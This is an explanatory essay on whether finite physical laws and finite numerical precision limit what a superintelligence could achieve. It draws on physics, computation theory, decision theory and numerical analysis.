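# Do finite physical laws and finite precision limit what a superintelligence could gain?

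## The argument from finite laws and finite digits

A superintelligence is a reasoner far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly all mental tasks, though still subject to the laws of physics. Nobody has built one, and people who write about the possibility disagree over how much it could do that humans cannot. Many assume it could do almost anything. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an investigation for the research group AI Impacts, calls this the assumption of "ample headroom" above humans and traces part of its appeal to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and could analyse all this information. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", in the future or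 the past. Laplace assumed that it already had the laws, the facts and the calculating power, all of which a real reasoner has to acquire.

The opposite suspicion, that intelligence at some point runs out of useful work, is also related to earlier scholarship. In a 2010 article on machines that design better machines, the philosopher David Chalmers listed what he called structural obstacles to that process. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) summarises them: intelligence may have an upper limit, humans may be unable to start the process, the gains may shrink at each step, or the improvement may get stuck at a local peak. Chalmers was asking whether intelligence could keep growing, while the argument from finite laws and finite digits is about how useful that growth would be. In principle, intelligence could go on rising forever without improving its results.

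The plainest statement of that argument is in *Does intelligence stop mattering for problem solving beyond a certain point*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board. The opening poster starts from the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, which the poster recalls as machines thousands of times smarter than humans by about 2045 and trillions of times smarter by 2099. The poster asks what anyone would do with that much intelligence, and compares it to horsepower. A lawnmower works well enough with 10 horsepower, and hardly any home needs one with more than 30 or 40. A car needs 200 or 300, and the largest ship engine the poster knows of produces about 110,000. An engineer could put 2,000 horsepower in a family car, but beyond a certain point the extra power does nothing to help it carry people at motorway speeds.

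The poster makes the same argument about precision. A 6 mm screw can't replace a 5 mm one, but the difference between 6.005 mm and 6.006 mm doesn't matter, and engineers use only about fifteen digits of pi although computers have calculated trillions. The poster applies this to intelligence with a rough scale that puts a squirrel at 2, a dog at 3, a chimpanzee at 4 and humans between 6 and 9, with geniuses at 9. Medicine has about 60,000 known conditions, and human biology is complex but finite. The poster suggests that a doctor at 25 might understand all of it, in which case a doctor at 4,000 would understand no more.

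The argument still allows for large gains from AI. On the poster's own scale, the best useful doctor is 16 points above a human genius, more than twice the distance from a squirrel to the genius. The poster also grants that the point of saturation is a long way off and that larger projects need more intelligence (a 25 "won't cut it" for engineering on the scale of a galaxy). The poster adds that a mind able to plan such a project might still be unable to carry it out because of the speed of light.

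Later in the thread, the poster argued that people who can construct one building can construct a country's worth without becoming more intelligent, so perhaps a project the size of the universe takes no more intelligence than one the size of a galaxy. If it does take more, some level Y, the poster asked what 10,000 times Y would add. One respondent answered that the complexity of a finite system is finite but usually grows exponentially with the system's size, unless something such as deliberate engineering limits it, so it may as well be infinite. Another said that there is room for improvement until a mind can, in one second, work out what dark matter is or how to reverse ageing, or at least name the data it would need. Both replies are good, and they address different parts of the argument.

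In *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, the novelist Hugh Howey reaches a similar conclusion with a looser argument. He thinks it as likely as not that there are finitely many things to know and infinitely many that nobody can know. He points to chess programs, which quickly passed the best humans and then slowed down at ratings a little over 3,500, and he expects computers in general to meet a limit "at some multiple beyond us". He does not calculate that multiple, just as the Straight Dope poster does not derive the figure of 25.

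### Five premises

Nobody in the thread lays the argument out step by step. Doing so makes it easier to see which steps carry the weight:

1. The laws that govern practical matters are few, and people know them.
2. Every practical task has a tolerance, meaning a largest error that still leaves the task successfully done, so finitely many digits suffice for it.
3. Such a task therefore has a finite difficulty, which some attainable intelligence can meet.
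4. Intelligence beyond that level gains nothing on the task.
5. The level is close enough to human ability, or to the ability of machines that people might actually build, to matter.

Most of the argument's problems come from the word "attainable" in premise 3, which premises 1 and 2 do not support. A task can have a finite difficulty and still be too hard for anything that will ever exist. In board games, for example, the rules are short and completely known, and nobody has to measure anything, so the first two premises hold. A best way to play also exists, since a player could in theory follow every line to the end of the game. Yet Hutter thinks that all the matter in the universe would probably not be enough to build a perfect Go player.

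Premise 4 looks safest for tasks like fitting the screw, which are either done or not done. It looks weaker where a slightly better result is always worth something, and weaker still where the result depends on beating somebody. Hutter suggests that in a society of nearly perfect reasoners, a tiny advantage could decide who survives, much as split seconds decide a race. He calls the analogy "admittedly weak", but even without it, performance that is good enough to do a job may not be good enough to beat a competitor.

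Even if the first four premises are all true, they establish only that a limit exists, not how high it is. They are as compatible with a limit of 25 million as with a limit of 25, and a limit of 25 million would make no difference to what anyone should expect from a superintelligence. Only premise 5 specifies the limit's height. The finiteness of physical law is no evidence for that premise, because the same laws would hold whether humans were just below the limit or far below it.

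The limited evidence available comes from comparing reasoners. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, judges a plateau at or near the human level unlikely, at least for large collectives of AI systems. It expects diminishing returns or hard limits in the growth of effective computing power to determine how far AI progresses. Hutter sees no good argument that humans are near the top of even the possible biological range. Unusually for someone on his side of the question, he adds that people may already be near-optimal at achieving their goals, a possibility he doubts but "cannot rule out".

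### Intelligence, returns, ceiling and headroom

The argument needs a definition of "intelligence" under which having more of it could fail to help. If the word covered everything that makes a machine powerful, including its factories and sensors, the claim would be false. Hutter uses the definition he proposed earlier with the computer scientist Shane Legg, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Mathematically, every reasoner gets a score between zero and one, equal to its expected performance averaged over all the environments it might face, with more weight on the simpler ones. A reasoner called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, but computable reasoners can approximate it more and more closely.

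So intelligence has an upper bound on this definition, and the proof uses no facts about physics. The bound supports the finite-laws argument less than it appears to, because an average of bounded scores is bounded whatever the world is like. Hutter rescales the scores to show how little the bound settles, replacing each reasoner's score I with 1/(1 − I). Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the new score grows without limit as the old one approaches 1, but every reasoner keeps its place in the ranking. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, but the exercise is a reason to be wary of phrases like "a thousand times smarter", and equally of the 25. Unless someone specifies what a point on the scale represents, the scores only rank reasoners. It is safer to measure a reasoner's results on a particular task.

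Speed and information need separating from intelligence too, and Hutter does it with a thought experiment about a reasoner and its surroundings. Speed both up equally and nothing changes between them; without an outside clock, nobody inside could tell. Speed up only the surroundings and the reasoner receives more information for each action it takes, but has less time to think about it. Speed up only the reasoner and it can think longer about each observation. Its decisions should improve, though there may be a limit to what anyone can do with a limited amount of information. Two programs that always give the same answers, one faster than the other, are hard to describe as differing in intelligence at all. (Horsepower, as it happens, measures how fast an engine does work, so the lawnmower suits an argument about speed better than one about intelligence. The respondent who wanted dark matter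 explained "in a single second" was partly asking for speed as well.)

Computing power is hard to place among these because a machine can use it to think faster, run more copies or search more deeply for a better answer. Only the last improves decisions made from the same evidence, but the others still matter a great deal in practice. *From AGI to ASI* lists faster processing and wider channels for input and output among the advantages of digital minds, and a machine that had reached the limit of useful intelligence would keep both.

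The rest of the argument uses three terms. *Returns to intelligence* are how much the outcome improves when the reasoner becomes more capable and everything else, including its data, time and tools, stays fixed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, popularized a closely related term in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In a footnote, he expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly while factors other than intelligence eventually limit its effect. The *ceiling* of a task is the best result any reasoner could reach with the given information and resources. *Headroom* is the distance between the best human performance and that ceiling.

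AI progress could stop before it reaches a ceiling in this sense. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes the limits of intelligence itself from the limits of a type of hardware, a family of algorithms and the available training data. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of that chip. If AI systems stalled next year for one of those reasons, that would not support the finite-laws argument.

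Heninger and Johnson distinguish two reasons why headroom can be small. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly. Their example is tic-tac-toe, which neither a careful ten-year-old nor a superintelligence ever loses. Or the task may be so hard that nobody can do it well, as with forecasting the weather for a particular day next month, where chaos magnifies the smallest gaps in the data. Extra intelligence is of little use in both cases, but only the second leaves a problem that neither people nor machines can solve.

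In the Straight Dope argument, a doctor at 25 stops improving because there is no medicine left to learn. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also predicts diminishing returns to reasoning, but for the opposite reason. It accepts that more computing greatly improves performance at theorem proving, coding and chess, but argues that in societies, markets and ecosystems, reasoning will run short of reliable information long before anyone has mastered them. The paper may well be right that performance in these areas has a low limit, but this does not show that human experts are anywhere near it. If they are far below it, a superintelligence would still have room to do better.

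### What a perfect forecast is worth

Decision theory has a way of putting a number on the part of a result that depends on knowing the facts. The *value of perfect information* is the most that a decision could be improved by knowing the uncertain facts exactly. Boncompte Pons (2018) gives the standard formula: take the expected result for someone who learns the facts before choosing, and subtract the best expected result for someone who must choose without them. Writing p(s) for the probability of a state of the world s, and u(a, s) for the result of taking action a in that state,

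value of perfect information = Σₛ p(s) · maxₐ u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) · u(a, s).

The two halves differ only in the order of the operations. In the first, the chooser sees the state before picking the best action for it, whereas in the second the chooser must pick one action for all the states.

Suppose it rains on 40% of days, and that carrying an umbrella is 1 unit of nuisance and getting soaked is 5. Someone who never carries the umbrella suffers an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2 units a day, and someone who always carries it suffers 1, so without a forecast it is best to carry it every day. Someone with a perfect forecast carries it only on wet days and suffers an average of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 units. No forecaster, however brilliant, can therefore reduce this person's average nuisance by more than 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 units a day.

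Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. In *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European weather centre ECMWF, Richardson derives its decision rule, which is to act whenever the probability of the bad event exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss. Here that ratio is 1/5, or 20%, so a 40% chance of rain is high enough to justify taking the umbrella.

Most real forecasts are neither useless nor perfect, so we can add a barometer to the story. It falls before 90% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. The chance of rain is 75% after a fall and about 8% otherwise, so under the rule, you carry the umbrella only when the barometer falls.

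| Policy | Average cost on a wet day | Average cost on a dry day | Average cost overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never carry the umbrella | 5 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Always carry it | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Carry it when the barometer falls | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Carry it on a perfect forecast | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |

In this example, we can separate the gains from better reasoning and better data. Someone who owns the barometer and knows how often it rains, but never takes an umbrella, incurs a cost of 2 a day. Better reasoning can reduce this to 0.68, first by comparing the two fixed policies and then by working out what the barometer means. If the barometer is the only evidence, even a superintelligence can't get the cost below 0.68. Removing the remaining 0.28 requires better data, such as a satellite picture.

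Richardson measures a forecast's worth as the share of the possible saving that it captures, which for the barometer is 0.32 out of 0.6, or 53%. His results from real forecasts show how much that share depends on the user. For single yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead, in the winter of 2001–02, users whose cost-loss ratio was about 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, while users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got nothing. When the forecasters gave probabilities instead, each user could apply their own threshold, so all users gained more and the forecasts became useful to a much wider range of them. Those figures are more than two decades old and are a poor guide to forecasts today, but the share still depends on the user, because that follows from the arithmetic. Headroom therefore depends on the stakes as well as the task, and the same improvement in prediction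 can be worth a lot to a fruit grower and nothing to neighbours with different stakes.

The 0.6 caps what a forecaster can add only when the choice is between carrying this umbrella and leaving it at home. A cleverer reasoner might add another option. If somebody invents a very light rain hood that costs 0.1 a day to carry, wearing it every day without a forecast beats using the umbrella with a perfect forecast. That gain comes from an option the original calculation didn't include, and once the hood is available, the value of perfect information drops to 0.06.

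## What follows from having short laws of physics

Of the argument's five premises, the first, that the laws governing practical matters are few and known, has the best evidence. The physicist Sean Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, defends nearly the same claim, but only for the energies, densities and temperatures that a typical person meets. This leaves out black holes, the early universe and dark matter. Within those limits, he argues, physicists already have the complete laws. These are the Standard Model, which describes the known particles and every force except gravity, and Einstein's theory of gravity where gravity is fairly weak. Physicists call the combination the Core Theory, and it fits into a single equation a few lines long.

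### Why undiscovered physics should not matter at everyday energies

*Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, objects that leading minds would have made this claim at many times in history, including the ancient Greeks and the physicists after Newton. Carroll's paper contains an answer, which is that nothing in Newton's law of gravity indicated where it would fail. It turned out to fail where gravity is very strong, but as far as anyone could tell beforehand, it might have failed where gravity is very weak, or for fast-moving objects.

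An effective field theory, the modern kind of quantum field theory, describes physics below a cutoff energy that physicists choose. Unknown physics above the cutoff can affect processes far below it only by changing the values of constants that physicists measure anyway and by adding corrections that shrink as the energy falls. The theory should therefore be accurate well below the cutoff, even in situations nobody has tested, as long as quantum mechanics and relativity hold and distant events don't influence each other directly.

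Physicists have tested particle collisions at energies well above those of everyday life. They measure these energies in electronvolts, the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. A bond between two carbon atoms has an energy of 3.6 electronvolts, a proton in a speeding bullet carries about 0.01, and one of the most energetic fusion reactions releases about 18 million. Carroll conservatively sets the upper limit of everyday life at 1 billion electronvolts. Accelerators have explored collisions between individual particles up to about 100 billion.

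That covers the known particles, but an unknown particle might also affect daily life. Here Carroll relies on crossing symmetry, a property of quantum field theory. If a new particle can bounce off an electron, then an electron colliding with its antiparticle can create the new particle, and the theory relates the rates of the two processes. Anything that interacts noticeably with ordinary matter should therefore turn up in colliders. Experiments at an earlier collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, measured how many kinds of light, invisible particle a Z boson can decay into. The result was 2.984, give or take 0.008, which matches the three known kinds of neutrino. This rules out another light particle that interacts as strongly as a neutrino does. Even neutrinos hardly interact at all. Of the roughly 10²¹ that pass through a person in a lifetime, about one interacts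 with an atom in the body.

Particles too heavy for colliders to produce would have to be very rare, or astronomers would have noticed their mass. A new force with a range above a tenth of a millimetre would have to be weaker than gravity. Ordinary electrical forces would mask one with a shorter range.

Carroll says this isn't a proof and lists some ways it could be wrong. A force might depend on how particles are arranged, so that a brain produces it and a cantaloupe doesn't. The outcomes of quantum measurements might follow a hidden pattern, or the world might not be entirely physical. He sees little reason to believe any of these. Even if one of the first two were true, there might still be few laws, though people would not yet know all of them.

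Chemists have had their own version of the claim for much longer. In a passage that the University of Rochester reproduces, the physicist Paul Dirac wrote in April 1929 that the laws behind "the whole of chemistry" were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that applying them exactly leads to "equations much too complicated to be soluble". In his next sentence, which people quote less often, he asked for approximate methods that could explain the main features of complex atoms "without too much computation".

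Dirac did not think that knowing the laws made the problems easy, and neither does Carroll. In a blog post, *Seriously, The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Really Are Completely Understood* (2010), Carroll compared knowing the laws to knowing the rules of chess, which doesn't make someone a grandmaster. He listed the weather, a cure for cancer and financial regulation among the things that people don't understand despite having the laws. Two of the best authorities for premise 1 therefore reject the step from it to premise 3, which says that some attainable intelligence can handle the difficulty of any practical task.

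### Short rules and long calculations

Computer scientists measure the length of a description separately from the work of unfolding it. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, written as a string of bits, is the length of the shortest program that makes a fixed general-purpose computer print it. *Logical depth* is roughly the time that the shortest program takes to run. Charles Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, defines it more carefully, to allow for programs that are slightly longer but much faster. Suppose somebody feeds the computer random bits as its program. Let P(x) be the probability that it prints x and stops, and Pₜ(x) the probability that it does so within t steps. Then x is *t deep with b bits of confidence* if

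Pₜ(x) / P(x) < 2⁻ᵇ.

If b is 10, programs that finish within t steps contribute less than a thousandth of the total probability of producing x.

An object can score high on one measure and low on the other. A million zeros have a short program that runs quickly, so both numbers are small. A million coin tosses have a high Kolmogorov complexity because the program has to contain the whole sequence, but they are shallow because it only has to print them. The second million digits of pi look just as random, but a short program can produce them by calculating pi and discarding the first million digits. Bennett thinks these digits may be deep, though nobody has proved that there is no quick way to calculate them.

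The cellular automaton Rule 110 shows how much can follow from a very short rule. It acts on an endless row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, and updates all of them at once. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify the rule completely:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
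|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell's next value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line, read as a binary number, is 110. From a single 1 in a row of zeros, the pattern grows leftwards as 1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111, 110001. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Matthew Cook, 2009) gives a procedure for turning any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a starting row for Rule 110. The automaton then carries out the machine's computation. *Threshold-based Network Structural Dynamics* (2021) explains that the starting row contains both the program and its input, and that if the program ever stops, the automaton settles into a state that repeats forever and contains the answer.

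The time this imitation takes grows only polynomially with the length of the computation, as *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) explains. According to *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007), imitating a computation of t steps takes time proportional to at most t² log t. Researchers originally assumed that the imitation took exponentially longer than the computation, in which case nearly all the rows might have been padding that a clever observer could skip. Because the slowdown is only polynomial, anyone who could always jump straight to a distant row could also jump to the end of every computation, and a theorem of complexity theory rules out such a universal shortcut. The billionth row may therefore take a huge amount of work to produce, even though its full description needs only the eight-bit rule, the starting row and about 30 bits to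 write "a billion".

Simple physical systems have the same ability. Bennett cites a proof that a single particle bouncing in a suitably shaped box can carry out any computation. Someone could launch the particle so that it enters a certain region only if White has a winning strategy in chess. The particle's laws of motion are very simple, but a physicist would have to solve chess to predict whether it will enter that region.

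Some systems with simple laws are still easy to predict. A planet circling a star follows an ellipse, so astronomers can calculate its position in a thousand years without working through the years between. Bennett gives the example of an old rock, which is shallow if a computer could quickly reproduce its long, uneventful history. He also points out a gap in the theory. Physical systems have limited room, which corresponds to a computer with limited memory, and nobody has proved that the longest computations in limited memory have no shortcut. Most complexity theorists expect they have none.

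A short law does have one real advantage, which is that it is easier to discover. Eray Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, considers a reasoner that searches systematically through all possible programs for the one that accurately simulates its data, trying shorter programs first and for longer. If that program is H bits long and takes time L to run, the search takes at most about

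L × 2^(H+1).

Shortening the law by one bit halves the second factor but doesn't change the first, the running time, and the reasoner must spend that time again whenever it uses the law. The finite-laws argument relies on H being small, but the difficulty of practical tasks depends largely on L.

Mathematics is a test case that involves no measurement. Its standard axioms fit on a page and have hardly changed in a century, yet mathematicians are still proving new theorems. *From AGI to ASI* lists, among recent results by AI systems, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof concerns fluids under an outside force and shows that a solution can break down in a finite time. If it holds up, an AI system has learned something new from equations that people have had since the first half of the nineteenth century.

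### The cost of applying the laws

In quantum mechanics, even writing down the problem can take too much memory. Two particles with two levels each, such as spins that can point up or down, have four combinations, and an exact description needs a number for each combination. Three particles need eight numbers, and N particles need 2ᴺ, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 particles. Özkural cites an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that the universe may have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits. Even at one bit per number, the list for 300 particles would be too long for the universe to store. A reasoner with a thousand times more memory could handle only ten more particles, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand.

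The figure applies to storing an arbitrary state exactly on an ordinary computer. Physicists can often compress states found in nature because those states have structure. A quantum computer could store any state of N such particles in N quantum bits, although reading the state out would yield only a little of the information. Still, the 2ᴺ scaling explains why physicists can't simply calculate a material's properties from Schrödinger's equation, the law that electrons in ordinary matter obey.

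A material's band gap is a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell can absorb, and transistors depend on it. In principle, a physicist can calculate it from Schrödinger's equation. But even a single unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons, each with three coordinates. On a crude grid of ten points per coordinate, a full description of the electrons' state needs 10⁸⁴ numbers.

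Density functional theory avoids this by working with the density of the electrons, which depends on only three coordinates however many electrons there are. Storing the density on the same crude grid takes 1,000 numbers. The theory is exact in principle, but nobody has a usable exact formula for one of its terms, which describes how electrons affect each other. The simplest approximation, called LDA, treats the electrons around each point as part of a gas of uniform density. It is fast, but often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two or more. A method called GW starts from a better description of how electrons interact, but takes much more computation.

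The extra cost grows with the size of the system. The work for LDA increases roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, and for GW roughly as the fourth power. Suppose that LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core machine, and ignore the other differences between the two methods. The running times are then:

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
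| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Even the slower method isn't exact. *Quasiparticle Self-Consistent GW Theory* (van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev, 2006) tested a refined version of GW that was very close for some materials but off by 7% for calcium oxide, 11% for zinc oxide and 8% for diamond, a very simple crystal. Physicists still find these calculations useful because they don't need exact answers to narrow down a long list of candidate materials. They can use a fast, rough method to discard 90% of the list, apply a slower one to the rest, and make only the last few in a laboratory.

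Machine learning has sped up chemistry calculations more clearly than it has made them more accurate. One approach is to train a model on the results of many density functional calculations so that it can imitate them. *The Open Molecules 2025 Dataset* (Levine et al., 2025) provides more than 100 million such calculations. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which took part, said that models trained on such data can be about 10,000 times faster than the original method. These models also learn the original method's errors.

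Another approach is to reduce the errors themselves. In *Accurate and Scalable Exchange-Correlation with Deep Learning* (2025), Luise and colleagues at Microsoft trained a neural network to supply the term that LDA approximates, using results from more accurate calculations that require far more computation. For the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms, they reported errors of about one kilocalorie per mole, which chemists call chemical accuracy, with about as much computation as ordinary density functional methods. This result is for the energies of small molecules rather than the band gaps of crystals, so it does not mean that the band-gap problem is solved.

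It does show that the trade-off between accuracy and computation can improve while the law stays the same. Intelligence has therefore brought gains in a field where premise 1 has held since the 1920s. Accuracy must also have some limit for a given amount of computing, but nobody knows what it is. A superintelligence might find much better approximations than today's, or human physicists might already have discovered most of the good ones.

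### Laws that hold at larger scales

Physicists who study solids and liquids have long objected to the idea that only the fundamental laws are worth having. The best-known statement of this objection is Philip Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson accepted that everything obeys the fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could start from them and reconstruct the world. He argued that large collections of particles behave in new ways that take as much original research to understand as the particles themselves did.

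One of Anderson's examples is ammonia, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen passes through the base and back about 30 billion times a second. In its stable state, the molecule is an equal combination of the two orientations, so it has no permanent electric direction even though the nitrogen end is slightly negative. A sugar molecule is much bigger and does not flip in this way, so it keeps whichever of its two mirror-image forms it started with. The laws treat both orientations alike in each case, but only the ammonia molecule shares that symmetry. Anderson argued that in an infinitely large system, the change to a state less symmetrical than the laws can become perfectly sharp.

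A commenter on Carroll's 2010 post cited Anderson's article against him and added that the tools physicists had to invent for such systems deserve to be called "new physics". Carroll had already granted most of this. He argued that the microscopic laws are complete, but said that this did not make them the right way to attack large-scale problems. Whether the tools count as new physics matters less here than the fact that physicists had to invent them.

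Robert Laughlin and David Pines took Anderson's view further in *The Theory of Everything* (2000). They called the equation for electrons and atomic nuclei the theory of everything for ordinary human purposes, and said that no computer that will ever exist could solve it accurately for more than about ten particles. This is too pessimistic if it means that accurate predictions are impossible, because chemists now calculate good energies for molecules with dozens of electrons. But it only slightly exaggerates how hard it is to store the complete quantum state on an ordinary computer.

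Their more interesting argument is about exact results. In the quantum Hall effect, a thin layer of very cold electrons in a strong magnetic field has an electrical resistance that depends only on two constants of nature and a simple number. Samples with different impurities agree to within a few parts in a billion. Laughlin and Pines pointed out that approximate calculations from the microscopic equation could never establish an exact result. The explanation comes from a principle that applies to the whole layer. They called states of matter like this "protectorates" because the principle protects their behaviour from microscopic differences.

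Someone who knows such a principle can predict the resistance without storing 2ᴺ numbers, or even knowing which atoms are in the sample. But premise 1 is only about the microscopic laws, and knowing those does not give anyone a list of the large-scale ones. Experimenters found superconductivity and the quantum Hall effect before theorists explained them. The finite-laws argument is therefore right that people know the laws governing electrons in practical matters, but it provides no evidence about how many useful large-scale laws remain undiscovered. A more intelligent reasoner might be better at finding them.

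### A question that no general method can answer

For some questions about matter, no general method of finding the answer exists, fast or slow. Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved this for the spectral gap in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015). The spectral gap is the difference between a system's lowest energy and its next lowest. A material is gapped if this difference stays above some fixed positive amount as the material gets larger, and gapless if the next levels come arbitrarily close to the lowest. The distinction affects how the material behaves at low temperatures.

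Cubitt and his colleagues designed interactions between neighbouring particles on a square grid so that the lowest-energy state encodes the history of a computation. Whether the material has a gap then depends on whether the computation ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. So no program can correctly decide, for every possible description of the interactions, whether the material has a gap, even though each description is only a finite list of numbers. More intelligence doesn't help, because the proof covers anything that works by computation.

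The proof concerns an infinite grid. Any finite piece of material has a finite list of energy levels, and a computer with enough time and memory could calculate the gap between the lowest two. The theorem therefore does not make any property of a real block of material uncomputable. It does undermine physicists' common practice of calculating the gap for small pieces, then larger ones, and extrapolating. For the materials in the proof, the trend can continue up to some enormous size and then reverse, and no general method can predict when this will happen.

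Those materials are also highly artificial, with a very large number of levels per particle. The theorem rules out a method that works in every case. But physicists have proved that particular materials have a gap or lack one, and a superintelligence could do the same for many more.

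## How many digits a practical task needs

Premise 2 of the finite-laws argument is that every practical task tolerates some error, so finitely many digits suffice for it. When the task is to make or measure something to a fixed tolerance, this is true, and the number of digits is easy to work out. Suppose a length has size S and may be wrong by at most T. Someone recording it only has to say which step of size T it falls on, and there are S/T steps. Writing whole numbers up to S/T takes about log₁₀(S/T) digits, so

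digits needed ≈ log₁₀(size / tolerance).

A ratio of a thousand takes three digits and a ratio of a million takes six. Making the tolerance ten times finer adds only one digit, so even extremely demanding tasks need few digits.

The forum poster's screw is 6 mm across, and the poster guessed that nothing finer than 0.1 mm matters. The ratio of these lengths is 60, whose base-10 logarithm is about 1.8, so two digits are enough. The guess is about right, because the international standard for metric threads allows the outer diameter of an ordinary 6 mm screw to vary by 0.18 mm.

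The poster said that NASA needs no more than 15 digits of pi for spacecraft. The agency's Jet Propulsion Laboratory does use 3.141592653589793, which has 15 decimals, for its most accurate navigation. In *How Many Decimals of Pi Do We Really Need?*, Rayman (2016), the laboratory's former chief engineer for mission operations, calculates the error this causes in a circle with a radius of 32 billion km, a distance that Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, will not reach until the late 2030s. Rounding pi changes it by 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶, and multiplying this by the circle's diameter gives an error of 1.5 cm in a circumference of 200 billion km. By the rule, that accuracy takes 16 digits, which the laboratory's value has, counting the 3. The standard 64-bit number format holds about as many, so engineers get this precision by default.

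Rayman then calculates how many decimals of pi would give the circumference of the observable universe, which has a radius of 46 billion light years, to within the width of a hydrogen atom. The circumference is about 2.7 × 10²⁷ metres and the atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres wide. The base-10 logarithm of the ratio is 37.4, and Rayman's answer is 37 decimals. Physicists expect ordinary ideas of distance to stop applying below the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. Measuring the universe to one Planck length takes about 62 decimals, close to the poster's figure of 60. The record for calculating pi had reached 105 trillion digits by March 2024, according to Live Science's *Why NASA uses only 16 of the 105 trillion digits of pi*, and nobody will ever use most of them in a measurement.

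The poster's further claim that nothing in the universe could require more than 60 digits is true only of measurements. Many websites prove their identity with a 617-digit whole number. Because this number isn't a measurement, an approximation won't work, and changing even one digit makes the proof fail.

### Digits lost in calculation

The rule gives the number of digits that an answer needs, but the data that go into the calculation may need more. How many more depends on the problem's *condition number*, which Higham (2020), in *What Is a Condition Number?*, defines as the sensitivity of the solution to small changes in the data. Roughly,

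relative error in the answer ≤ condition number × relative error in the data.

If the condition number is 10ᵗ and the data are accurate to s digits, the answer is accurate to about s − t digits, according to a rule of thumb in the University of Illinois' *Condition Numbers*.

*What is the Condition Number of a Matrix?* (Moler, 2017) gives a pair of equations that can be read as two shopping bills. The first is £4.10 for 4.1 kg of apples and 2.8 kg of pears. The second, at the same prices per kilo, is £9.70 for 9.7 kg of apples and 6.6 kg of pears. Solving the equations gives a price of £1 a kilo for apples and nothing for pears. If the first bill had been £4.11, the answer would have been 34p for apples and 97p for pears. The condition number is 1,623, so the calculation can lose about three digits, and the bills have only three. The answer is this sensitive because both baskets contain apples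 and pears in nearly the same proportion, 1.46 to 1 and 1.47 to 1, so the second bill adds almost no information.

Cleverer arithmetic can't recover the lost digits. Driscoll and Braun, in *Conditioning of linear systems*, point out that the possible loss doesn't depend on the algorithm, because rounding the data is enough to cause it. In their example with 14 unknowns, ordinary 16-digit arithmetic produces an error of more than 400%, which leaves no correct digits. The actual loss can be smaller than this worst case. When Moler used the same apples-and-pears coefficients in a different calculation, the condition number guaranteed only 12 or 13 correct digits, but more than 15 were correct.

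A cleverer reasoner can, however, pose the problem differently so that it needs several fewer digits. If the shopper had bought only apples on the first trip, an error of a penny would hardly have mattered. Equations like Driscoll and Braun's arise when somebody fits a curve by adding up powers of x, which are so similar in shape that they are hard to distinguish using the data. Building the same curve from Legendre polynomials, which mathematicians chose to overlap as little as possible, removes most of the sensitivity to error.

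None of this refutes premise 2. As long as the condition number is finite, finitely many digits still suffice, and we only have to add a term to the rule:

digits needed in the data ≈ log₁₀(size / tolerance) + log₁₀(condition number).

But it does mean that nobody can work out how many digits a task needs from the tolerance of the finished product alone, as the poster did with the screw. The second term can be much larger than the first, and in a chaotic system such as the weather, it grows the further ahead someone tries to predict.

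### How tolerances have tightened

The first term isn't fixed either, because a tolerance depends on what someone wants the object for. In slides for the optics company ZEISS, Bihr (2022) imagines three mirrors, each enlarged to the size of Germany. The largest bump would be 5 metres high on a household mirror, 2 cm on a mirror for use in space and 0.1 mm on a mirror in a machine that makes computer chips. If Germany is 850 km long, these mirrors need about 5, 8 and 10 digits.

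The household mirror is good enough for shaving, and polishing it further would waste money. The chip-making mirror has to be so smooth because it reflects extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. ZEISS's *The light behind the digital age* explains that this light can print structures as small as 13 nanometres. In the newest generation of these machines, the typical error is about 20 picometres, a fraction of the width of an atom, according to Wischmeier, Graeupner and colleagues (2021). ZEISS says chips made with this generation of machines have been on sale since 2026.

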